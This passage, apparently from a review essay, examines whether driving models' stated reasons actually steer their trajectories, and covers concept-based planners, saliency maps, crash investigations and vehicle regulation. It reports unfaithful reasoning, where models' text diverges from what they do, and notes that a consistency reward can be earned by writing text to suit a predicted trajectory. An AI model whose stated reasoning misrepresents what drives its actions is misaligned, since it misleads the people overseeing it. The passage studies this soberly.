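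That conclusion is well supported for ORION and mostly for AutoVLA, but the 19% figure is a poor measure for Alpamayo-1.5. Blanking the cameras removes the whole road and produces images unlike any in normal driving, so changing one sentence should have a much smaller effect. Suppose the edited text says the car will pass half a metre to the left of the lane's centre instead of half a metre to the right. A trajectory that follows the edit completely moves by at most a metre, so an average shift of 0.64 metres is considerable.

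A small effect can also be a sign of good driving. One of the edits replaces a decision to stop for a pedestrian on a crossing with a statement that the way ahead is clear. A model that follows its camera input over this sentence is behaving safely, but the experiment can't distinguish it from a model that ignores its text entirely, because the trajectory barely changes in either case.

The distances also don't include direction, so a trajectory that moves 0.64 metres might have changed in line with the new decision or in some other way. Because the edits target the decision, they test the "nudge right" part of a reason much more directly than the "because of the truck" part.

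### Inventing a pedestrian on an empty road

Some of these gaps disappear if the road is empty and the inserted text describes an obstacle. In the Uber study *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment in the CARLA simulator with ORION and both Alpamayo models. As a control, they removed each model's own text and reinserted it using the same procedure, which did not change the planned trajectory at all.

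When the text for Alpamayo-1.5 described a car in the way, its planned position two seconds ahead moved back by an average of 0.39 metres. When the text called for acceleration, the planned position moved forward by 0.08 metres. These shifts add up because a car replans many times and each plan starts from where the last one left it. In closed-loop driving, with text about a nonexistent car inserted throughout, the car it was driving had travelled 20.1 metres less than normal after 5.9 seconds. With text about a pedestrian, it had travelled 14.9 metres less. The stated reason therefore has a large effect on this model's driving, in the direction its meaning implies.

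A model's stated reasons can make its driving worse. On a suburban road with no traffic, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote about speed bumps and animals that weren't there, got stuck, and failed to finish in all four attempts. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced its text with an instruction to accelerate, it finished every time.

ORION also responded to inserted text, but not to its meaning. Inserting a reason that ORION had written while braking shortened the plan at three seconds by 0.437 metres. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.429 metres, and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.846 metres. Yet ORION's text agreed with its driving in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the situation, while Alpamayo-1.5's agreement sometimes fell below 50%. Agreement between text and driving is therefore a poor guide to whether the text influences the driving.

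Nguyen and colleagues warn that their figures for Alpamayo are probably upper limits. NVIDIA trained the models on real video, so they may get less visual information from simulated images and rely more on the text. The text also had less influence when a real obstacle was visually prominent. The experiment with invented obstacles shows that Alpamayo-1.5's decoder can follow the meaning of a sentence. It is uncertain how much it does so on real streets, and the smaller shifts that Manalu and colleagues measured on real recordings may be a better estimate.

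### Does the car go to the stated side?

Manalu and colleagues also compared unedited reasons with the accompanying trajectories. They selected scenes where, according to the text, the car would go left or right, and checked which side the trajectory ended on.

| Model and test set | Ended on the stated side | Gap between the median endpoints for "left" and "right" |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 7.06 m |
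| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | not given |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 0.01 m |

The results for the Alpamayo models are about what chance would produce. Manalu and colleagues infer that the stated side provides almost no information about where these models' trajectories go. That is true of the endpoint, but the endpoint is the wrong measure of a nudge, because *Alpamayo-R1* defines a nudge within the lane as a temporary offset and a nudge across the lane line as a brief crossing followed by a return.

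Suppose the text reads "nudge right", and the car moves half a metre to the right, passes a truck and returns to the centre of its lane. On a straight road, the trajectory ends almost exactly in the middle, so a difference of a few centimetres determines whether it counts as left or right. On a road that bends left, it ends metres to the left, although the car did what the text described. A fairer test would measure the car's distance from the lane's centre as it passes the obstacle.

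Manalu and colleagues don't report how many of the 155 cases were nudges. The gap of one centimetre suggests that most were. If many had been turns at junctions, Alpamayo-1.5 would have to turn the wrong way about half the time, which is unlikely for a model that can drive at all. The study shows individual scenes where the stated nudge and the trajectory disagree, so the problem may be real, but the figure of 71 in 155 doesn't measure how common it is.

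AutoVLA's high score also needs careful interpretation. A gap of seven metres is typical of turns and lane changes, which an endpoint captures well. But AutoVLA receives a driving instruction, such as to turn left, as input, so the text and the trajectory could both follow the instruction without either affecting the other. That would explain how AutoVLA can go to the stated side 93% of the time on DriveLM and hardly react when someone negates its decision.

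### Removing the object that the reason names

To test whether the object named in a model's stated reason affected its driving plan, Manalu and colleagues removed that object from the images. They used an image editor that also erases shadows and reflections, and checked the results by hand. This gave them 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. Each model then wrote a new reason and planned a new trajectory from the edited images.

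None of the new reasons treated the missing object as still there. This shows that the models weren't just repeating stock phrases about trucks and pedestrians. But this only tests whether the text describes the scene, and the trajectory did not always follow the text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first planned to nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its trajectory stayed about the same.

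A trajectory that stays the same when the truck is removed suggests that the truck was not needed for the decision, whatever the stated reason. Manalu and colleagues inspected every case by hand but give only examples of the disagreements, so the study doesn't show how common they are.

### Reasoning as a by-product

A year earlier, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) proposed in *More Than Meets the Eye?* that the text these models produce is a by-product of training and plays no part in choosing the trajectory. They call this the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis. They built about 50,000 training examples from nuPlan recordings, with reasons written by GPT-4.1, and trained versions of the same vision-language model with different information removed.

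With images, reasons and a text description of the car's motion and route, the model scored 92.4 out of 100 in closed-loop tests over three seconds. It scored 92.6 without the reasons and 92.5 without reasons or images. Removing only the description of motion and route lowered the score to 79.2. These models had learned mainly to continue what the car was already doing, like Ego-MLP, which planned from the car's own motion without any cameras.

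Song and colleagues edited the reasoning of a fixed model, though Manalu and colleagues describe this work as only comparing differently trained models. When Song and colleagues replaced the decision in the written reason with an incompatible one from another scene, the score went from 92.4 to 92.2. In another test, they mirrored the sideways part of the car's recorded motion. In every sample they inspected, the model still wrote a correct reason for the real scene, such as a reason to turn left, but then planned a turn in the opposite direction.

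This is strong evidence about the models they trained. Their analysis of attention adds less. In the last layer, 27% of the trajectory's attention went to the description of motion and route, 19% to the written reason and 2% to the images. A 19% share isn't negligible, and attention doesn't measure influence anyway.

The by-product hypothesis may not hold for driving models in general. Song and colleagues found that adding reinforcement learning did not repair the link between the stated reason and the trajectory, which they take as a sign that the problem is fundamental. However, they rewarded position, speed and the format of the answer, but not whether the trajectory matched the reason, so training did little to make the model use the reason. Alpamayo-1.5, whose training included a reward for that match, is a counterexample. The hypothesis applies when a model can drive well without its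 text and training does nothing to connect the text to the driving.

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, give it some indirect support. They asked 13 models which objects in a scene affected the car and what it would do if, say, a green light had been red. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than chance. Models that answered better were not measurably better at planning a trajectory for the altered scene. Many trajectories either changed too much or didn't change from the original scene. A comparison between models is weak evidence about whether one model's text steers its own driving, but it does show that fluent answers about causes don't come with the matching behaviour.

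### Training the text and the trajectory to agree

Several developers have adopted matching rewards like NVIDIA's. *WorkDrive* (2026), a model for driving through roadworks, multiplies a reward for the correct format by a score for how well the declared manoeuvre agrees with the trajectory's average curvature. Averaging has the same problem as looking at the endpoint. A car that steers right around a cone and then left again has an average curvature near zero, so the score may not register a correct nudge.

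*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) points out that rewards during training don't guarantee consistency on the road, and proposes checking the text against the trajectory while the car is driving. Such a monitor could catch a car that writes "stop" while planning to accelerate, but not ORION's problem, where the text and the driving usually agree even though the meaning of the text doesn't affect the driving.

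A matching reward has a related weakness, because a model can earn it either by making the trajectory follow the text or by predicting its own trajectory and writing text to suit. Only an intervention on the text shows which has happened. Nguyen and colleagues found that inserted text had three to five times as much effect on Alpamayo-1.5 as on Alpamayo-R1, and they attribute the difference to Alpamayo-1.5's reinforcement learning. (The published version of R1 had only imitation training, according to Manalu and colleagues.) The comparison is the best available evidence that such reinforcement learning makes the trajectory depend on the text. But Nguyen and colleagues also mention that Alpamayo-1.5 has a stronger vision-language model and more training data, which could explain some of the difference.

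### A planner that has to use its explanation

Researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional described the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, in a *Nature* paper of September 2026. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, CW-Net sits in the middle of a neural planner and converts the planner's internal activity into scores for named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", rather than into free text. The last part of the planner has to use those concepts to choose the trajectory, and a display shows them to the person in the car. The researchers trained the module on 130 million labelled examples and also trained it to reproduce the original planner's decisions.

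The explanation is therefore part of how the decision is made. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026), a Motional engineer and co-author of the paper, writes that CW-Net's final stage acts only on these concepts, whereas explanations in natural language may be inaccurate. Unlike Alpamayo, CW-Net gives its final stage no separate access to the images. Tomov reports that its driving performance differed by less than 1% from that of leading planners.

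On a test drive, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the cause. The team removed the cone, but the car still stopped. CW-Net's display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle. This named concept contradicted the driver's theory, whereas a saliency map highlighting that stretch of road would have been compatible with it.

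In another test, the car stopped for a cyclist every time, but it was a separate emergency system that braked. The planner had chosen a trajectory that would have caused a collision. The safety driver had reasonably believed that the planner was responding to the cyclist, and became more cautious around cyclists after the concepts showed that it wasn't. CW-Net showed that a concept was missing from the planner's decision, but it doesn't explain the emergency system that caused the braking.

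Tomov and MIT News both call the explanations causally faithful. This is justified for the step from concepts to trajectory, but not for the earlier step from sensor data to concepts. The display could show that the planner had registered a stopped vehicle, but not what in the sensor data had led it to do so. As with the bird classifiers, a concept's label is also only as reliable as the training behind it. Moreover, the explanations are faithful to the planner with CW-Net inside it. They explain the original planner only to the extent that the two make decisions in the same way, and similar driving doesn't prove that they do.

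## When an explanation justifies a driving decision

CW-Net's display helped the Motional team work out why a car kept stopping near a traffic cone, but no one needed it to know that the car shouldn't have stopped. Justifying a decision, unlike explaining it, requires a standard of acceptable conduct, such as traffic law or what a careful driver would have done.

Writers on automated driving often don't distinguish between explaining a decision and justifying it. In their survey *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021) write that highly automated vehicles should "explain or justify their decisions". They define an explanation as information that gives, in an intelligible way, a reason or part of a reason for an outcome, which doesn't require the reason to be a good one. But their definition of accountability, taken from Doshi-Velez and colleagues, does include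 standards, since it is the ability to determine whether a decision complied with procedural and substantive standards and to hold someone responsible if it did not.

### A school bus and a parked van

A recent case from Austin, Texas, shows that a decision can have a good explanation and no justification. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a Waymo car that stopped on January 12, 2026, for an oncoming school bus. The bus was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

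The agent's reply is very likely why the car set off again, although the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. The reply doesn't make the decision acceptable, and neither does the fact that five other vehicles also passed the bus, because the signals were on and Texas law requires drivers to stop for them. The explanation is still useful because it raises questions such as why the agent got it wrong and why a wrong answer was enough to move the car. Waymo had already recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software. In November 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

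The street with the parked van is the opposite case. Suppose the pedestrian steps out 18 metres ahead and the car brakes, but only because the van's hazard lights are flashing. A car travelling at 40 km/h must slow at about 3.4 metres per second squared to stop within 18 metres, which is firm but manageable. The braking is easy to defend because a person was entering the lane, the car had room to stop, and carrying on would have endangered her. This defence is sound and does not depend on what the model computed.

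The situation on the street can be enough to determine whether the braking was acceptable, regardless of the model's reasons. But whether anyone should rely on the model again depends partly on why it braked, because the next van may not have its hazard lights on. A faithful explanation is therefore evidence about the model's reliability, even when it adds nothing to the defence of a particular decision.

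### From a marked pedestrian to proper conduct

Someone who looks at a saliency map and feels reassured has probably reasoned roughly as follows:

1. The map marks the pedestrian.
2. So the model recognised her as a pedestrian.
3. So it braked because of her.
4. So it acted properly.

Published work seldom sets out all four steps, but it often covers some of them. Samadi and colleagues, for instance, inferred from their altered images that a stop-or-go network had learned relevant features. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, argue that interpretable techniques "have immense potential to improve safety". That may well be true, since an engineer can use a saliency map to find a fault and repair it. In that case the repair makes the car safer, but the map doesn't show that any particular decision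 was proper.

The starting point assumes that the saliency map is faithful, which has to be shown with the kinds of tests described earlier. Showing that the model recognised the pedestrian also takes evidence of what it registered at the marked place, because the same mark could appear if the model had treated her as a cyclist, a post or part of the van. An engineer could replace her in the image with a post of the same size and check whether the plan changes. A labelled box around her would also help, provided a test had shown that the trajectory depends on the box.

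A driving model can recognise a pedestrian but brake for another reason. If the car ahead was also braking, the model might have slowed just as much without the pedestrian. To find out, an engineer has to run the model again with the pedestrian removed from the scene, and once more with the pedestrian as the only reason to brake, because either cue alone might have been enough. The engineer must then confirm that the model's plan operated the brakes. When Motional's test car stopped for a cyclist, something other than the model's plan operated them.

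The last step requires a standard of conduct, which examining the model cannot supply. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 12 metres ahead of a car, and the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared, starting half a second after she appears. The car would hit her at 40 km/h, because it needs about 14.4 metres to stop, but at 30 km/h it would stop in about 9.1 metres. The saliency map could mark her equally brightly in both cases, and the model could have braked because of her in both. Judging whether 40 km/h was too fast for a street where a van hid the pavement requires a standard of careful driving, applied to a decision the car made before she was visible.

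### Whether explanations help people judge

These gaps would matter less if people could tell when a map should reassure them. Experiments so far suggest that maps help only a little. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations* tested 64 people.

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports a study in which participants predicted how an image classifier would label pictures. Those who saw saliency maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who did not. The difference is about half a standard deviation and only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). The maps accounted for about 6% of the variation between participants.

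An older experiment, reported in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), was less encouraging. In it, 50 online workers looked at saliency maps and rated how much a picture and its caption had each mattered to a classifier. Using the maps, they correctly identified which mattered more 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so their confidence could not be used to pick out the correct judgements.

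Maps may be more useful for spotting errors. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review of experiments with saliency maps, reports as one of the observed outcomes that maps help more when the AI is wrong than when it is right. Predicting a model's output is also a limited test of understanding. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) calls it a minimal requirement and notes that success at it doesn't necessarily lead to better joint performance by people and AI. A person might correctly predict that a car will drive through a red light without knowing how to prevent it.

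These experiments used image classifiers. Researchers who study automated driving have mostly tested other displays, and their results suggest that trust and awareness can depend on different things. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) put 48 drivers in a simulator in which the automated car failed without warning. Each driver faced six hazards, including a pedestrian emerging from behind a parked vehicle. One group had no extra display, one saw boxes around the objects the car had detected, one saw the car's planned path as a green line, and one saw both. If the car had not detected the pedestrian, she had no box around her or the green line ran straight through her.

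The boxes raised drivers' awareness of the situation most, while the planned path raised their trust most. A carmaker that chose a display by asking drivers how much they trusted the car would therefore have picked the planned path, even though the analysis suggests that the displays improved takeovers by raising awareness. The groups were small because the experiment also divided drivers between day and night.

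Drivers can supervise a car better while trusting it less. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) describes an experiment by Helldin and colleagues in which bars showed how uncertain the automation was. Drivers who saw the bars took control sooner and trusted the car less. In another experiment, a simple human-like symbol for uncertainty raised both trust and awareness. The two displays gave similar information, and their opposite effects on trust may be due to how the designers drew it.

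Passengers can't take over, but explanations still affect how they feel. In *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024), 39 people rode in a simulated car that announced reasons for its actions. Vague announcements hid the car's perception errors, while specific ones, such as "Stopping because cyclist stopped on my lane", revealed when it had misidentified something. Passengers became more anxious when specific announcements revealed more errors. The findings on perceived safety are harder to interpret, because vague announcements lowered it according to the abstract but had no significant effect according to the introduction.

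More anxiety is reasonable if the errors are dangerous, but some are harmless, such as mistaking a van for a bus. A passenger who hears only a vague announcement can't tell which kind the car is making. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) notes that laypeople may detect a car's errors more easily than errors in medical diagnosis, because they know the basics of driving. That knowledge helps when the announcement contradicts what they see on the street, but not when a model brakes for hazard lights and announces a pedestrian who is really there.

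In a survey for *What's Happening* (2025), 27 of 30 people believed that explanations would significantly improve their trust in an automated car. They may be right, but neither the survey nor the two simulator studies establish that explanations would help passengers tell a good driving decision from a bad one.

### The Tempe crash

Investigators with detailed records and time to study them can do much better than passengers. On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had separate stages for perception, path prediction and planning, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in emergencies. In its final report, the NTSB used the car's logs to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

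| Seconds before impact | Logged classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
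| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The sensors tracked the woman until the crash, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time her classification changed, the software predicted her path without using her earlier positions. It treated her as stationary or assigned her the usual goal of the new class, such as travelling along the lane. It assigned no goal to objects in the "other" class. As a result, the planner treated her as a series of new objects, none of them crossing the road, even though she was walking across it.

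Even a correct label might not have been enough, because the software did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing. It could predict that they would cross only from their movement, and only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* says the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, when only extreme braking or steering could have prevented it. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any such manoeuvre because it was worried about false alarms. When the delay ended, the crash was unavoidable, and the system was designed not to brake fully just to reduce the force of an impact. The car sounded an alert, started a plan to slow down gradually, and hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

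A saliency map for the detector could have highlighted her several seconds earlier, but it would have been wrong to conclude that the system had recognised a pedestrian. The car also slowed from 44.8 to 40.5 mph for a planned right turn at the next junction, before it started any slowdown for her. Someone with only a saliency map and a record of the speed could easily have concluded that the car was slowing for the pedestrian.

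The log showed how the software failed in enough detail for Uber to change specific parts of the design. The revised software kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. Uber also removed the one-second delay and permitted emergency braking to reduce the force of a crash.

The NTSB needed evidence from outside the log to judge how the car drove. It calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start responding in time to prevent the crash. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators had occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks, so the company should have anticipated the risk. Uber had added the delay because it worried about false alarms, and the NTSB accepted that a short delay might be technically reasonable in a system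 still under development. But it found that the delay reduced safety, particularly combined with the decision not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable. Uber's reason for the delay therefore did not justify the overall design.

The detailed account of the software also did not settle who was responsible. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by a television show she was streaming on her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

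### What an end-to-end model would have had to record

An end-to-end model might have had no entry such as "bicycle, stationary" to log. Saving its internal activity would give investigators millions of numbers without labels. They would instead need to run the model again exactly as it ran that night. Whatever the law requires, the car would have to save:

- the sensor data the model received, going back as far as its memory reaches, along with the car's speed, the route instruction and any other inputs;
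- the exact version of the network, the contents of its memory and any random numbers it used, since planners such as Alpamayo start from random values;
- every trajectory it planned, with the time, and the scores of any candidates it rejected;
- everything that came between the trajectory and the brakes, including delays, safety checks and the driver's use of the pedals.

If the network also produced boxes or text, the car should save those too, but investigators would have to test whether the trajectory depended on them.

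With such a record, investigators could test for faults like those in Tempe. They could remove the bicycle but not the woman from the images. If the car then braked in time, the bicycle was part of the problem. They could place the same woman on a crosswalk to find out whether the model predicted that people would cross only there. They could also alter the earlier frames so that she seemed to be standing still, to check whether the model used her movement. If the plan stayed the same, the model had probably ignored her movement, much as Uber's software did each time it reclassified her.

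Each experiment would need a realistic edit of the sensor data, which could introduce other changes. Investigators would also have to think of the right experiment. In Tempe, they could read the changing classifications from a table, although they needed Uber's description of the design to learn that the system discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions with each change. The record of what happened after planning would be just as important with an end-to-end model, since a one-second delay could occur between any planner and the brakes.

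### The Katy crash

Investigators can sometimes learn a lot about a crash without examining the driving model. In Katy, Texas, on June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 continued straight where the road required a right turn, hit a house and killed a person inside. The driver told police that he had the self-driving software on, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026). NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), confirms that he had engaged it. But data recovered from the car indicated that he had then overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone.

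The pedal reading explains the speed, and understanding it doesn't require interpreting a neural network. It doesn't explain why the driver pressed the pedal, and the preliminary report does not describe what Tesla's network had detected or planned. If the driver hadn't touched the pedal, investigators would have needed a much fuller record, like the one they would have needed in Tempe if that car had used an end-to-end model. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

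### Evidence supplied by the maker

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, publicly blamed the accelerator pedal within days of the Katy crash. The NTSB's preliminary findings later supported what he wrote about the pedal. A maker's evidence can therefore be correct even when the maker has a strong interest in the result. However, a pedal position is a single measurement with a clear meaning, whereas a saliency map depends on the method, baseline and output, all of which the maker usually chooses.

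A manufacturer can make an explanation look right without changing how the car behaves. An investigator should therefore give little weight to a manufacturer's reassuring saliency map or written explanation unless someone independent can reproduce it from the recorded data and test it against what the model does.

Uber ran its September 2018 software on the sensor data from the Tempe crash and told the NTSB that the new version would have classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. Replaying the recorded data was a sensible test, and the result may be accurate. But the test was not independent, and it used the scene Uber's engineers had the most reason to fix, so it is weak evidence about how the software would handle a different pedestrian on a different road.

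Volvo, which built the car, also ran simulations. They suggested that the car's standard emergency braking, which Uber had switched off, might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. According to the NTSB, Thatcham Research in the United Kingdom drove the same model of car at a crash dummy pushing a bicycle, at the same speed as in Tempe. The car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. This is stronger evidence than either company's simulation because an outside organisation tested a real car.

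## What vehicle regulations require to be explained

In Tempe, investigators had to work with whatever Uber's software had logged. Regulators increasingly decide what a manufacturer must log, and they also require documents about a vehicle before it goes on sale. For the street with the parked van, a regulator could require four kinds of information: an explanation of how the model turns camera images into braking, a record that the car braked hard at a certain time and place, an argument that the car is acceptably safe around people who step out from behind vans, and a manual that warns the owner not to use the system in snow. Current rules require a good deal of the last three kinds but little explanation of how the model works.

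### The UN rules of June 2026

On June 24, 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations (WP.29) adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task in the conditions they were designed for. The rules come in two versions with different legal force, as Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) explain in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*. UN Regulation No. 185 is binding and falls under a 1958 agreement among countries that approve vehicles before sale, including the EU members and Japan. An approval in one participating country counts in the others. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides whether and how to write it into its own law.

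Neither version bound any manufacturer in early December 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month. But the United Nations (2026) sent members formal notice of Regulation 185 on July 30, and the text remains a draft for six months after that date. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the members object.

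The rules cover driverless cars and cars that let the driver look away. According to Inside Global Tech (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, they do not cover driver assistance. They would therefore apply to a robotaxi like Waymo's, but not to the software in Tesla customers' cars while it still requires an attentive driver.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the rules rely less on fixed tests with pass marks than on the manufacturer's safety management system, its safety case and monitoring after sale. A safety management system is the set of processes a company uses to design, test, monitor and repair its product. Auditors examine this system, and the duty extends to suppliers.

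A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. In the van example, the claim might be that when a pedestrian steps out, the car avoids her whenever a "competent and careful human driver", the standard in the UN rules, would. The argument might be that engineers identified the relevant speeds, distances and lighting conditions and that the car met the standard in all of them. The evidence would come from simulation, a test track and public roads.

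A manufacturer could complete this safety case without knowing why its network brakes. If every van in the tests had its hazard lights on, a model that brakes for the lights could produce the same evidence as one that brakes for the van. An auditor would have to notice that no test had the lights off and ask for some that did.

In May 2026 the UK proposed clarifying that manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the level of a competent and careful driver, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). For example, a manufacturer might have to state whether such a driver would have slowed to 30 km/h beside the van. That would help people judge whether a decision was justified, even if it revealed nothing about the network.

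Cars also need a data storage system for automated driving. Manufacturers have to report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Sandhu and colleagues write that reportable events include collisions, emergency manoeuvres, cybersecurity incidents and driving outside the permitted conditions, and that the detailed logs are meant to help determine responsibility after an incident.

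The only provision on machine learning in their account is an assumption that the software will not learn in the car in ways that change its driving in real time. This restricts when a model may change, but a frozen network can be as hard to interpret as one that is still learning.

A guidance document of November 13, 2026, explains how to apply the rules. GlobalAutoRegs lists its subjects, including the structure of a safety case, test environments and monitoring after sale, but not explainability or machine learning. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an earlier version was not meant to add obligations. A summary can omit a clause, but Japan's proposal in October to discuss possible requirements for end-to-end systems also suggests that the adopted text contains no such requirements.

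### The EU's rules for driverless vehicles

Since 2022, the EU has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles in predefined areas or on predefined routes, and for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself (*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*). Manufacturers could register at most 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added safety rules for valet parking at up to 30 km/h, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* made unlimited production possible for that use. Neither changed the duties to document, record and report.

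| Kind of duty | What Regulation 2022/1426 requires |
|---|---|
| Explanation of the system's workings | A description of its functions, an outline of its software architecture, and an account of how each input affects its behaviour |
| Record of events | The time, place, software version and, "as appropriate", the reason for each of 17 kinds of event |
| Argument for safety | A safety concept, an analysis of hazards, and test results showing that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk |
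| Information for users | An operating manual with a functional description, restrictions on use, and instructions for failures |

Under the clause closest to an interpretability requirement, manufacturers must list all input and sensed variables, with "a description of how each variable affects the ADS behaviour" (ADS means automated driving system). Engineers can describe the effect of a car's own speed, even in an end-to-end model, by varying that one number and reporting how the plan changes. Such a test would have shown how heavily VAD relied on its speed input.

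Camera images are harder to describe, and the regulation does not define "variable". A manufacturer could treat a whole image as one variable and write that the images influence the planned path, which is true but nearly useless. Nobody could write the description if every pixel counted as a variable. Saliency maps would not solve this problem, because each map covers a single decision and, under the impossibility theorem, scores from methods such as integrated gradients do not reliably show how the output would change if the input changed.

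The approval authority also spot-checks whether the argumentation behind the safety concept is "understandable and logical". This applies to the manufacturer's reasoning about safety, which can be clear even if the network is hard to interpret. The manufacturer holds the most sensitive analysis itself, but must open it to inspection and keep it for ten years after production ends.

Other requirements concern only the car's behaviour. In towns and on rural roads, a car must reduce its impact speed by at least 20 km/h if a pedestrian crosses from behind an obstruction. A car that passes the obstruction at 40 km/h and hits the pedestrian at 20 km/h would meet this requirement, whatever made it brake.

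The log records less than the table may suggest. If the car brakes hard for the pedestrian, it has to record the start of an emergency operation and, as appropriate, the reason. The regulation does not specify how detailed the reason must be, so "collision risk" might be enough, and an investigator couldn't tell from that whether the model had responded to the pedestrian or the lights. If the car hits her without reacting, there is no emergency operation to record. The log may then contain only the collision, since the software cannot record a reason for missing something it did not detect.

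A log of this kind would not have been enough to explain the Tempe crash. It need not include an object's changing classifications, and its time stamps need only be accurate to within a second either way, so investigators could not have relied on them to detect Uber's one-second delay. It also need not include camera images or planned trajectories, which investigators would need to rerun an end-to-end model. A separate event data recorder, where fitted, adds measurements of the crash itself.

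The log would be more useful in a case like the school bus in Austin. The list of events includes a car's requests to remote staff and the staff's input, so an investigator could establish that the car had sent a request for help and received an answer before it moved off.

Manufacturers must notify the authorities of serious crashes without delay. They have a month to report certain other problems, such as driving outside the permitted conditions, and they submit a yearly report with figures per hour or per kilometre driven. The authorities can request the supporting data. The regulation gives no comparable right to someone the car has injured, so access to the logs depends on other EU or national law.

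Passengers have a right to "adequate information" where safe operation requires it. For instance, the car must signal a major failure or a planned safe stop. The operating manual describes what the system does in general, but neither this information nor the manual gives passengers the reason for a particular manoeuvre.

### The AI Act, the UK, the United States and China

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets transparency and logging requirements for high-risk systems, but as adopted it does not apply most of them directly to type-approved vehicles. Instead, the European Commission must take them into account when writing future vehicle rules. One requirement is that people using a system should be able to interpret its output, so those rules could eventually require explanations. The Act itself does not entitle anyone to an explanation of a driving decision.

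The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also focuses on how vehicles drive. A self-driving vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally without a human monitoring it, and ministers must set safety principles that aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. The Act makes it an offence for a company to withhold safety information or give false information in certain circumstances. It also provides for inspectors to investigate incidents to reduce future risks, not to assign blame. An inspector may well want to know why a model failed to brake, but the Act does not require companies to use models that would make it possible to find out.

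The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems in force in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, led the American delegation in the UN talks. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), after a vote to adopt, each country is expected to begin incorporating all or part of the text or to notify the UN in writing of why it can't.

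NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and is accepting comments until July 31, 2027. GlobalAutoRegs lists 15 possible chapters for it, including ones on the safety case and on data capture and reporting, but none on explaining a model's decisions.

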